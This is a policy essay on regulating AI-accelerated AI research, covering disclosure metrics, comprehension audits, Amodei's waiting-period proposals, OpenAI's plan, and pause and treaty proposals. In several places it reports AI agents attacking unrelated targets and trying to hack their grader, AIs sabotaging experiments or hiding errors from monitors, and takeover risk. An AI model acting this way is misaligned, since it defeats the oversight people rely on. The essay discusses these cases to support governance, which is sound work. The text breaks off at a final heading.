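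Regulators would also want to know how far the best internal model is ahead of the best public one. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before the public did, as Pistillo notes, so an official who judged the field by released products could be half a year behind. Charnock and colleagues would have companies describe the areas where their internal models outperform public ones, and report scores on a few tests of research skill after each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever came sooner. Their proposal also covers publicly released models that a company uses for sensitive internal work, so that the company could not avoid reporting on a model by releasing it.

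Compute figures are harder to embellish than staff surveys. If AI agents take over research, a company will probably use more of its compute to run models internally. It may also spend more on compute and less on salaries, so Chan and colleagues suggest reporting compute as a percentage of all research spending. That percentage could also rise because chips became more expensive or the company paid for one very large training run, so it would be most useful alongside a breakdown of what the compute was for.

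Incident reports would cover cases where AI systems tried to undermine real research, for example by sabotaging an experiment or hiding their own misbehaviour. A company with good detectors will find more incidents than one that barely looks, so the count needs careful interpretation. Chan and colleagues recommend reading the metrics together. A rise in both AI involvement in high-stakes decisions and defects in AI-written work would be more worrying than either rise alone.

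### METR's case for informing the public

METR has pressed for wider disclosure since early 2025. That March, it urged the US government to measure how far the leading developers had automated their research and to prepare reporting requirements for large training runs and deployments. METR also has a proposal for better informing the public about loss-of-control risks from frontier development.

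For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR more direct access to non-public information, and more control over what it wrote, than outside evaluators had received before. METR concluded that the whole industry should adopt periodic outside assessments of the risks from developers' internal use of AI. Participation was voluntary, so a company with something to hide could have declined.

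Cotra thinks outside assessors' first and more urgent task is to produce evidence, although much of the debate about them concerns whether they can verify what companies claim. She argues that investigators should form hypotheses about a company's models, find ways to test those hypotheses and publish as much of the underlying data as they can. Readers would still have to trust that the investigators were not lying, but could check their judgement themselves. She thinks METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in came fairly close to that standard, although it left out the investigators' prompts and code.

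Publication would also help other developers. Law and custom make it hard for competitors to exchange detailed information in private, so a company's safety researchers learn what their rivals do mainly from public documents. Cotra finds that these documents rarely contain enough detail for researchers to copy a method. Publication would also give a say to scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from speed than company employees do.

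At present an assessor has to justify in advance each piece of information it wants to publish, a norm that Cotra calls extremely unfortunate. A disclosure law could instead make the company justify what it withholds. SB 53 already does this on a small scale. A developer may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from its published documents, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) discusses the most extreme form of openness, in which anything one AI researcher can see, everyone can see. Cotra thinks this would make rules much easier to write and enforce. Companies are unlikely to accept it while their rivals keep their secrets.

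### Comprehension audits

A company could report all of these figures accurately while its staff lost track of what their AI agents were building. Bodkin and colleagues therefore propose testing the people. In a comprehension audit, researchers explain their work to an outside expert, much as a doctoral student defends a thesis. The process has six stages:

1. Auditors with the technical skill of the staff they will question spend time inside the company learning its systems and methods.
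2. They follow code changes, experiments and approval decisions, and watch for signs that people are paying less attention.
3. They choose a piece of work, such as a change to the training recipe. Whoever directed it and accepted the result is responsible for it, even if AI agents did nearly everything. Auditors pick some pieces at random.
4. The people responsible get short notice, so that they cannot cram. In a meeting of perhaps ninety minutes, they explain without AI help what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. At least one of them must understand each important aspect, but nobody has to explain things about neural networks that the whole industry does not understand. The auditors then grade the work as a pass, a conditional pass or a failure.
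5. After a failure, the company pauses development of the work and any release or internal use of systems that depend on it until staff have fixed the problem. Staff can appeal to a review board, but the pause continues in the meantime. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release anything and has to withdraw earlier releases.
6. The review board looks for trends and adjusts the grading, and the company publishes a redacted summary.

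The auditors can cover a large company by sampling. If a share *p* of the work would fail an audit, *n* random audits find at least one failure with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, assuming failures are independent. When a quarter of the work would fail, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding a failure. When only 5% would fail, auditors need 90 audits for the same chance, so those looking for rarer problems would have to rely more on warning signs.

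Some evidence suggests that human reviewers are paying less attention. Bodkin and colleagues studied open-source AI projects at 224 organisations and found that the median regular contributor submitted 183% more code in the second quarter of 2026 than in early 2024. Over the same period, human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their earlier rate on changes with detectable AI use and to 46% on changes without it. AI authorship therefore cannot fully explain the decline, unless much of the AI use went undetected. Comments are only a rough proxy for understanding, and the pattern may differ in a frontier developer's private code.

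Nobody has yet tried a comprehension audit at a frontier developer, and the pilot that Bodkin and colleagues suggest would not require the company to stop any work. The full scheme goes well beyond disclosure, since a failed audit stops work. A team could also pass the audit on dangerous work, because the audit tests whether people understand the work. But the scheme would give regulators a rule they could act on without first measuring how fast AI research was going.

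### Trade secrets

The main objection to mandatory disclosure is that a report detailed enough to help a regulator will also help a rival. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives, as a reason for relying on outside assessors, that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious users and some, such as compute and training information, is commercially sensitive. The objection is strong where a report would describe a new training method, which a competitor could copy without repeating the research. It is weaker for a figure showing how much compute runs AI agents, which would reveal something about a company's strategy but not how its agents work.

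Confidential filing deals with much of the problem. Charnock and colleagues propose filing compute figures privately, limiting public reports to broad summaries and delaying the publication of some details. Chan and colleagues recommend confidential reports to governments on subversion incidents, AI's part in high-stakes decisions, the distribution of compute and compute's share of spending. Officials might then publish industry-wide totals or averages.

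Publishing only an average conceals less than it seems to when the industry is so small. Suppose AI agents use 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of research compute at four developers, and the government publishes the average, 35%. The developer at 20% can work out that its three rivals average 40% and conclude that it is behind. But neither that developer nor the public can tell which company is at 50%, the one people would most want to know about. The regulator needs the individual figures even if it publishes only the average.

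Confidential reporting also loses some of the benefits of disclosure. Outside scientists cannot correct a report they cannot read, and a company feels little public pressure over a figure that only an official has seen. The conflict is sharpest for evidence about the speed of research itself. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lacks most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because Anthropic removed it on the ground that it could speed up other developers.

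Protecting trade secrets is a good reason to keep some reports from the public, but a poor reason to keep them from the government, provided that officials can store them securely. Developers may also have the less respectable worry that regulators will dislike what they read. Charnock and colleagues concede that confidential filing cannot remove that risk, but argue that a company is better off finding a dangerous practice before it causes an accident.

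## The view that the law should set a speed limit

Under today's disclosure laws, a regulator that finds a dangerous practice in a developer's confidential report can do very little about it. California can fine a company for ignoring its own safety framework, but it cannot hold back a model or slow the research the model is helping with. Some people want the law to give a public agency both powers. Amodei has made one of the most detailed proposals, in three essays published in June, September and November 2026, and he asked for more each time.

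### June: a power to block releases

Until 2026, Anthropic had mostly asked lawmakers for disclosure. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take or how best to test for them, so a detailed law would probably have created pointless work and missed the biggest risks. He says that Anthropic has had this trouble with its own safety policy, and that when a company fixes its requirements in advance, the ones that matter very little can take 95% of the effort. Anthropic therefore wanted disclosure first, so that lawmakers could use what they learned to write precise rules.

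By June, Amodei thought the evidence had arrived. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's summary of the legislation it proposed alongside his essay, reports that the company's Mythos Preview model had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. A disclosure law could make a developer describe an ability like that, but the developer could still release the model. Amodei wanted something closer to the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft designs before airlines can fly them. Outside testers would examine each frontier model, and the government could block or reverse its release if the model failed to meet high safety standards.

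The proposed law would cover models trained with more than 10^25 operations, if their developers earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research and development. The spending test would include well-funded laboratories with nothing to sell yet. The main duties in California's and New York's laws do not apply to such laboratories because they depend on revenue. Testing would cover biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three dangers worse. Fines would depend on worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations.

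Anthropic also wanted to stop developers from choosing lenient evaluators. The Decoder reported that each developer would have to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to it, under a system that rates evaluators and assigns them to companies. Developers would publish a risk report at least every six months. Officials would review the thresholds for coverage at least once a year and eventually base them on capabilities, because the compute needed to train a dangerous model will probably fall.

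The June plan did little about the improvement loop. It listed automated research as a danger, but its main remedy was a power over deployment, and Amodei described that power in terms of release. A developer with a model too dangerous to sell might still have used it to help develop a successor. The comparison with aviation fails here because an unreleased aircraft does not help its maker design the next one.

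### September: reasons to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) added the aim of slowing the advance of capabilities so that safety work could keep up. One of his two reasons for changing his mind was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build it. Outside evidence for this was thin, and the Institute for Progress had pointed out weeks earlier that independent benchmarks showed no recent speed-up.

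His other reason was the July break-in at Hugging Face, in which AI agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system grading them. Amodei worried that in six to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

The September essay also contains Amodei's best argument against relying on disclosure. Anthropic's reports on its models already run to hundreds of pages, but he admitted that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, seized on that sentence as a concession that a long report may still be incomplete.

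Amodei proposed three steps. First, frontier developers would host embedded evaluators, which Anthropic promised to do regardless of what its rivals did. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law made such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He said little about who would enforce a limit if companies failed to agree on one.

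### November: a draft law

In his November essay, Amodei outlined a law for Congress to pass, based on five principles: risk assessment, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI's use in AI research, and government power over the pace of frontier AI development. The law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

The first three principles extend the June plan to what happens inside a company. A developer would have to assess the risks each time it started training a new frontier model or using one internally. The government could block training and internal use as well as commercial release. That covers the case the June plan left open, where a company uses its most dangerous model for research but never sells it.

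The proposed speed limit, quoted in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), is a waiting period. For an initial period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, nobody could use a significantly more capable new model to improve future frontier models, and a qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. The law needs to draw a line between acceptable and dangerous uses of AI in research, which Amodei points out can range from mundane jobs, such as making chips' calculations more efficient, to full recursive self-improvement, which he thinks would be dangerous for any company to attempt.

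With a waiting period, Congress would only have to decide how long the newest model must stay out of AI research, so that people have a chance to find the model's flaws before it helps build its successor. Congress would not have to decide what share of the research AI may do, a limit nobody yet knows how to set.

The last principle gives the agency a more open-ended power. In September Amodei had suggested that governments could slow the frontier either by limiting the compute that developers spend on capabilities research or by blocking models that cross capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* that Amodei now prefers thresholds because they reward companies for making models safer. A cap on compute would slow careful and careless developers equally.

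Lifland, who works on forecasts and policy at the AI Futures Project, prefers the caps. An inspector can count chips, but an agency applying thresholds must judge whether safety has kept up with capability, and he thinks those judgements would be disputed because the science of risk assessment is too weak. He is probably right that such judgements are difficult. Parekh says that combining testing with thresholds comes close to requiring a licence to train, since the agency could stop a training run even without an imminent danger.

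### One model from training to release

Suppose a developer already sells model A and wants to build a much stronger model, B. Training takes 100 days, and Congress has set the wait at 90 days from the end of training. The table shows how the November scheme would apply to B if testers found a problem.

| Day | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The developer assesses the risks of training B, including its alignment, monitoring and security, and starts | The developer, unless the agency blocks the run |
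| 1–100 | Embedded evaluators check whether safeguards are adequate and work as described | The developer runs the training; the evaluators form their own view of its safety |
| 100 | Training ends, B proves far more capable than A, and the wait begins | Congress would have to choose between the developer and the agency |
| 101 | The developer completes another risk assessment and gives B to its safety and security staff | The developer, unless the agency blocks internal use |
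| 101–150 | Government or licensed testers examine B for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and national security risks | The testers |
| 150 | The testers find that B sometimes hides errors from its monitors, and the agency adds 60 days to the wait | The agency |
| 250 | The extended wait ends and B starts work on its successor, C | The developer |
| 260 | B goes on sale | The developer, unless the agency blocks release |

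The developer takes each step on its own initiative, but the agency can block the training run, block internal use, extend the wait and block release. During the wait, the developer's researchers can keep using A to plan C, and could even begin training C. The wait therefore slows research without stopping it, and Lifland expects a delay of only about two months before AI can do all AI research.

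The wait also does not delay B's release to customers. If B had passed its tests, the developer might have put it on sale on day 151, while its own researchers still could not use it for work on C. A rival could then buy access to B and use it to build a better model of its own. Congress could apply the wait to customers too, but someone would have to check what they were doing with B. Holding back general release until the wait ended would be much easier to enforce, although hospitals and software companies would get B later than necessary.

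### Where the definitions matter

The wait applies only to a model with "significantly greater capabilities", and a developer could exploit a loose definition by improving its models in small steps. If the law counted a 10% gain on some agreed scale as significant, a developer could train four models in a row, each 9% better than the last, and end up 41% ahead without ever having to wait. Comparing each new model with the last one that completed a wait would prevent this, because the second model would already be 19% ahead.

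Congress would also have to decide which existing models to compare a new one with. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day rule covers only models that advance the frontier. If the law used that test, the leading company would wait after every major model while the second-place company caught up without waiting. If the law compared each model with its developer's earlier ones, every company would wait, but a company far behind would lose time over a model no more capable than those already on sale. The choice would affect who leads the industry, so companies will probably fight over it.

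Defining the forbidden research is harder. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes Anthropic's rule, which keeps a new model out of "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". Because that wording depends on purpose, it may not cover an engineer who asks B to fix a slow data pipeline only to save money, even though the fix will also speed up the next training run. Amodei's legislative proposal depends on use instead, and would bar anyone from using the model to "enhance" future capabilities. That might cover the engineer, but staff often cannot know in advance what a piece of work will improve. A list of prohibited activities, such as designing training methods or writing practice tasks for the next model, would give them clearer guidance, though the agency would have to keep it up to date.

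Anthropic lets safety and security staff use a new model during its 14-day wait, according to *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026). There is a good case for the same exemption in law, because keeping the best model from security work would leave the company more vulnerable to theft. Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, and its models found many of them.

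But safety research and capabilities research overlap. Anthropic's agents were doing safety research when they studied whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one, but the same methods might also help a developer train models on tasks that people cannot grade. A company in a hurry could describe much of its work as safety research. The exemption is also risky because a model with an undetected flaw could pass that flaw on while helping to make its successor safe. Embedded evaluators could check what staff did with the model. Without them, enforcement would depend on the developer's own labels.

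### OpenAI's evaluator without a veto

OpenAI published its own plan for a federal law on June 2, eight days before Anthropic's. It would require developers to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluate a frontier model before release. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) reviewed the plan line by line for the Institute for Security and Technology and found that CAISI could not block a release, and that a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed a deadline. The requirement would therefore depend on CAISI having enough staff to finish its evaluations on time.

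In the example above, OpenAI's plan would allow B to go on sale even after testers found that it hid errors from its monitors. If the testers were too busy to examine B, it could go on sale without anyone outside the company knowing that it hid errors. The plan would still hold developers liable for severe harms, which might discourage a company from ignoring a bad result. But Khan points out that OpenAI states this liability as a single principle and leaves lawmakers to turn it into a workable rule.

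Without a deadline, an agency with a veto could hold up a harmless model simply because it lacked staff. A law could give the agency both a fixed time to decide and the power to stop the release if it found an unacceptable risk. Congress would still have to choose what happens when time runs out. OpenAI's proposal favours the developer by letting the release go ahead. Blocking the release until the agency decides would give developers a strong reason to lobby for a well-funded agency.

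OpenAI's blueprint contains no speed limit. It would have CAISI measure progress towards recursive self-improvement. The methods for doing so do not yet exist, and CAISI would develop them with the companies it measures. Khan thinks the government could instead obtain the necessary access and expertise and do the evaluations itself. She argues that, because there are only about five frontier developers, government testing could also be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. Her argument also applies to Amodei's plan, since he would accept either government testers or licensed private ones.

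The companies also disagree about how far federal law should override state law. OpenAI would write rules from California, New York and Illinois into federal law and then override the states. Khan warns that Congress can override state laws at once but the federal tests will take years to develop, so there might be a period when neither system works. In June Anthropic accepted an override if the federal law was at least as strong as its own framework. By November Amodei wanted federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

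On the day Amodei's November essay was published, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Developers would raise these limits only as safeguards were shown to work. According to Parekh, the proposal did not specify a waiting period, enforcement or a role for government. The lack of a government role is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's June blueprint, which left decisions about the pace of AI to democratic processes rather than to any one company.

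### Who should write the rules

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes the dangers worse, and believes regulation can change what companies find profitable. He objects to Amodei having a part in deciding how regulation should do this. Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed to slow it down. The company was preparing to sell shares, had made a profit for two quarters in a row and was boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf would take Amodei's writing "just seriously enough to stop entrusting him with so much power".

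Anthropic has an interest in how the rules turn out, since a leading developer gains if a law slows its challengers. Khan's complaint that OpenAI's audits and tests would act as a "tollbooth" for start-ups trying to reach the frontier also applies to Anthropic's plan, although the plan's thresholds spare small companies until they reach the frontier. Amodei's preference for capability thresholds over compute caps also suits Anthropic, which buys enormous amounts of compute. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day he published the November essay, which is weak evidence but suggests that investors did not expect the rules to hurt the company.

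Other parts of the draft are less favorable to Anthropic. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that complying with the new law should not protect developers from liability when they fail to take reasonable care. Anthropic could also face stricter state laws on top of the federal one, and a wait that applied only to frontier models would set back the leading company the most.

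Karpf was responding to the September plan, which relied heavily on companies to agree on limits among themselves. The November draft meets part of his objection by giving the decisions to Congress and a public agency. But an agency that depended on Anthropic to explain the technology might still end up doing what Anthropic wanted. Khan raises the same concern about OpenAI's plan, arguing that an institution that keeps updating its standards is always open to influence from whoever knows the most. She wants policymakers to develop enough expertise to do more than ratify what companies propose. Karpf's objection is a strong reason for others to rewrite Amodei's draft, but a weaker reason to reject a waiting period, which other people can judge on its merits.

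### Political misuse

A government that can block a model could also punish a company it dislikes or protect one it favours. It might not even need to block a model to do this, because the leading American companies are so closely matched that repeatedly extending one company's wait could put another ahead. Amodei shares some of this fear. In June he wrote that AI may soon be too powerful to entrust fully to either governments or companies, and that both need checks.

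Amodei's June plan would limit the blocking power to the four named risks, require officials to consider an outside assessment and add protections against political favouritism. In November he asked for a "well-defined administrative process" to prevent arbitrary and secret decisions. According to Khan, federal administrative law already requires an agency that changes a binding rule to publish its proposal, take comments and give reasons. Amodei also suggested in June that anyone facing regulatory or legal action should have access to AI at least as capable as the government's, which would help a small developer contest a decision.

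These safeguards are sensible, but the November plan would make them harder to uphold. Testing would now cover national security risks, a much vaguer category than biological weapons and one in which American courts often defer to the president. Blocking a training run is also harder to justify than blocking a release, because nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. The agency would have to rely on a forecast, which is easier to manipulate than a test result.

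The initial waiting period is the part least open to abuse. If every model that meets the definition waits the same 60 days, no official has to approve or condemn a particular company. Most of the danger comes from the power to extend the wait. Congress could limit that power by capping the length of each extension, requiring written reasons and allowing a quick appeal to a court. Lifland sees "many huge problems" with giving the government a power to block, but still prefers it to letting companies weigh the public's risk against their own benefit.

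Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, and Parekh reports that Senate Democrats are preparing comprehensive AI legislation. Any bill would still need the signature of President Trump, who said in September that AI companies should police themselves.

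## The view that development should stop until it is safe

Some critics want developers to stop, because Amodei's waiting period would still leave them heading for superintelligence whether or not anyone had learned to control it. Superintelligence means AI that is far better than people at nearly every mental task.

Olle Häggström, a mathematical statistician at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, with no idea where the edge is. In his view, Amodei's September essay proposed slowing to about 50, but the only safe choice is to stop. After the November essay, he changed the 50 to 85 because he calculated that Anthropic's 14-day wait might gain humanity less than three months.

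Anthropic has admitted that it often could not tell whether a model had crossed one of its own thresholds, and no test shows how many more generations a developer can build before losing control of one. But slowing down does help if researchers can see a danger shortly before they reach it, because a slower developer advances less between noticing the danger and stopping. Amodei is betting that slower progress will give researchers that much warning.

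Häggström's *How humanity could survive the AI crisis* describes three main ways of avoiding disaster. AI progress could hit a severe technical obstacle, or alignment, the problem of making AI pursue what people intend, could turn out much easier than expected. If neither happens, people have to impose a moratorium, the only one of the three they can choose, either indefinitely or until there are guarantees of safety. After METR published its assessment of research acceleration at Anthropic in November, Häggström (2026) called for the emergency brakes "pretty much immediately" in *Crunch time is now more than ever*.

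Häggström also thinks a company should stop even if its rivals carry on. He argues that anyone on track to destroy the world should take every chance to delay or prevent it, unconditionally. But if a rival would get there just as soon, one company's stop delays nothing. Supporters of "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness", the position he backs, hope that stopping would also alert others to the danger. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes a less drastic version, in which a company would stop its capabilities research on terms it defined itself, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume training if nobody followed.

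### Christiano's call for a pause

Paul Christiano called for a pause, speaking as a private citizen, in an interview published on November 16 (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He had led alignment work at OpenAI and later AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, and had recently joined OpenAI's board. He estimated about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down. He put the risk of an AI takeover in that year closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers went ahead at full speed.

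Christiano wants the pause soon because of the risk of theft. Suppose an American company builds a very powerful model, finds it dangerous and holds it back. He thinks there is a good chance that the model, or the methods behind it, would leak or be stolen. If China had a copy, slowing down would be too risky for the American company, even if it saw its own models going wrong. He therefore wants developers to pause further progress on algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets.

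Accounts differ on what Christiano thinks should happen before a pause ends. Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, describes a pause on certain kinds of algorithmic progress until security is substantially better. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, he would also wait for alignment. That could greatly change the length of a pause, because companies know roughly what the hard engineering work of better security involves, but nobody knows how long alignment will take. Christiano gives no current approach better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control.

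His probabilities are one expert's judgement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks an AI able to take over AI research is somewhat less likely than not to arrive in 2027, and worries that some people are overreacting. But he has not seen a plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if someone built it that soon.

### The 2023 letter and what followed

In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, asked developers to pause training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The leading developers did not pause. Later that year hundreds of prominent figures signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support for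 it and "broad scientific consensus" that it would be safe.

In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counted at least four similar warnings since 2023 from more senior people. He thought Coxon's stood out for its reach and the political climate at the time, and not obviously for its argument.

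Amodei believes a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers would have had nothing useful to do with the time. He compares studying alignment on that year's models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls the current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight", and thinks an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the danger. His view also helps the case for stopping, since the models researchers would study during a halt already exist.

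### A treaty against superintelligence

None of these appeals explained how a worldwide stop would work. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute tried to explain this in a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Member countries would promise not to build superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI superhuman enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They would also promise not to do or allow anything that would "materially advance" towards it. This wider promise is necessary because somebody could pass the point of no return by accident. The draft also presumes that anyone who exceeds its training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence, so inspectors do not have to prove intent.

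| Training | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No approval needed |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 operations | Approval and monitoring |
| More than 10^24 operations | Ban |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10^23 operations | Ban |

These limits are very low. The main duties in California's law begin at 10^26 operations, a hundred times the level at which the ban would start. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, so the ban would make it illegal to train a similar model from scratch. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026), who presented a condensed version of the draft at a conference, chose cautious figures because nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous. They expect negotiators to revise the figures.

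Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to be in a monitored facility. At full capacity, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so they would need two years to reach 10^24 operations. Someone with a small private cluster could therefore break the ban only very slowly, at least with today's methods.

### Why the draft restricts research

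Methods improve, though, and the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability has historically fallen about threefold each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a run of 10^22 operations would produce a model as capable as one that takes 10^24 today. Nobody would need approval for such a run, and 16 H100s could finish it in about a week. Governments would eventually have to monitor ordinary people's computers, which might not work and which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable.

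Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven, equal to roughly two years of progress at once. Another jump like that could undermine the limits with little warning, and a completely different kind of AI might need far less compute than current methods.

The draft would therefore ban research that advances AI towards superintelligence and research that could defeat the treaty's inspections. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they hope to keep the ban fairly narrow. They also expect compliance to be easier to check because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such research. They point out that governments already restrict research on nuclear and chemical weapons. But AI research is harder to separate into safe and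 dangerous kinds. A better way to train a medical model may also be a better way to train a general one, and officials would have to decide which work to forbid.

A bigger problem, which has appeared since 2025, is that a developer could obey every limit on training while its existing models searched for better algorithms. Scher and colleagues wanted to halt progress before AI could automate AI research. They warn that once it can, governments have to control how people run existing models as well as how they train new ones, but the draft deals mainly with training. By autumn 2026 Anthropic said it had met its own threshold for automated research. The research ban would make it illegal to use models this way, but to catch violations inspectors would have to examine what the models were doing, which would be much more intrusive than counting chips.

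### Who would run the halt, and when it would end

The United States and China would lead the coalition as the first members of its executive council, which could later admit other powerful states. A technical body would authorise AI development and help revise the definition of dangerous activities.

A different version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The draft treaty would create an International Superintelligence Agency with a 15-member council made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected countries. Each member would have one vote, and a simple majority would settle most questions. The agency's head could change the training limits immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless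 the council approved it.

The website's version is fairer to the rest of the world. But the United States and China would have two of the 15 votes and no veto over a body that could shut down their most valuable industry. They are more likely to accept a council they control.

Under either version, people could go on using today's AI, train small models freely and build specialised systems such as self-driving cars. Under the website's version, the council could also permit, by a two-thirds vote, larger training runs for medical technology, safety evaluations and other purposes that the agency considered safe.

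Scher and colleagues do not specify exact conditions for ending the halt. They suggest that alignment researchers should first have a years-long record of solving the problems they set out to solve, and should agree on which methods would work for superintelligence. The world would also need strong controls on misuse and a single, globally monitored project to continue development. Governments might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. All this could take decades. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will does not exist yet, and that their plan would mean giving up useful AI and the United States' lead, and would create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse.

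### Amodei's objections

Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from it, and he believes developers can build it safely.

The worry about authoritarian states counts heavily against a long American pause without a treaty. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then use the time to try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing. This is a reasonable answer to the charge that a pause means surrender, but six months is very little time to negotiate. The START treaty on nuclear weapons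 took nine years of intermittent talks. If Christiano is right about theft, however, continuing development could also give China the technology.

Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, replies to such arguments by imagining a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising drawbridge, saving five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. No sane passenger would agree. But the comparison understates the harm of delay, since people would die waiting for cures.

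About 60 million people die each year. Even if AI would otherwise prevent all of those deaths, a year's delay would lose roughly as many lives, on average, as a 0.7% risk of killing all 8.2 billion people alive. A one-year pause is therefore worth it if it lowers the risk of extinction by one percentage point, while a 20-year halt would have to lower it by about 15 points. The reductions needed should in fact be much smaller, because no AI will prevent every death and because extinction would also prevent all future lives. Still, lost benefits are a serious objection to a halt of decades, though a weak one to a halt of a year.

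A short pause might also turn into a long one. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that huge investment drives current progress and that investors would be hard to win back after a pause. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) thinks the risk of never restarting is low. She compares the worry to that of a person on fire who refuses to be put out for fear of never getting warm again. Investors may well leave for some years, but a technology as valuable as Amodei expects would probably bring them back.

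The remaining objection is that AI can be built safely, and the other two largely depend on it. Amodei argues that the size of the risk depends on choices such as how carefully developers train a model and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe development was impossible. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei mostly asserts that AI will turn out well instead of arguing for it. Lifland does not think researchers are within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI's help. Scher and colleagues point to easier problems that developers have not solved, such as stopping models from lying to users. Amodei is right that careful choices reduce the risk, but that doesn't show they can make it small in the time available. His promise to stop also leaves the decision to Anthropic,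 which is competing for the lead.

### A halt and the option to halt

Someone can reject a halt now and still want the means to impose one later. In June Anthropic proposed a mechanism to monitor and enforce an optional pause, according to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*, and many signatories of the July open letter wanted the same option. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) calls the ability to hold back AI development when safety requires it "capability restraint". Carlsmith works at Anthropic but wrote in a personal capacity.

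Much of the practical work is the same whether governments pause now or only prepare the option to pause later. They would need to know where the chips are and agree on what a pause forbids, and the staged version of the Institute's plan also begins with transparency and measures to build trust. But if governments only prepare the option, somebody has to recognise when to use it. The website's draft advises against steps that only preserve the option, because its drafters think the situation is already out of control and may not become clearer in time to act.

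A halt also becomes harder to enforce over time. Chips spread to more places, governments may build secret facilities, and inspectors have to find smaller clusters as algorithms improve. If governments want to be able to halt development in 2030, they need to start tracking chips well before then.

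## The view that government should not set the pace

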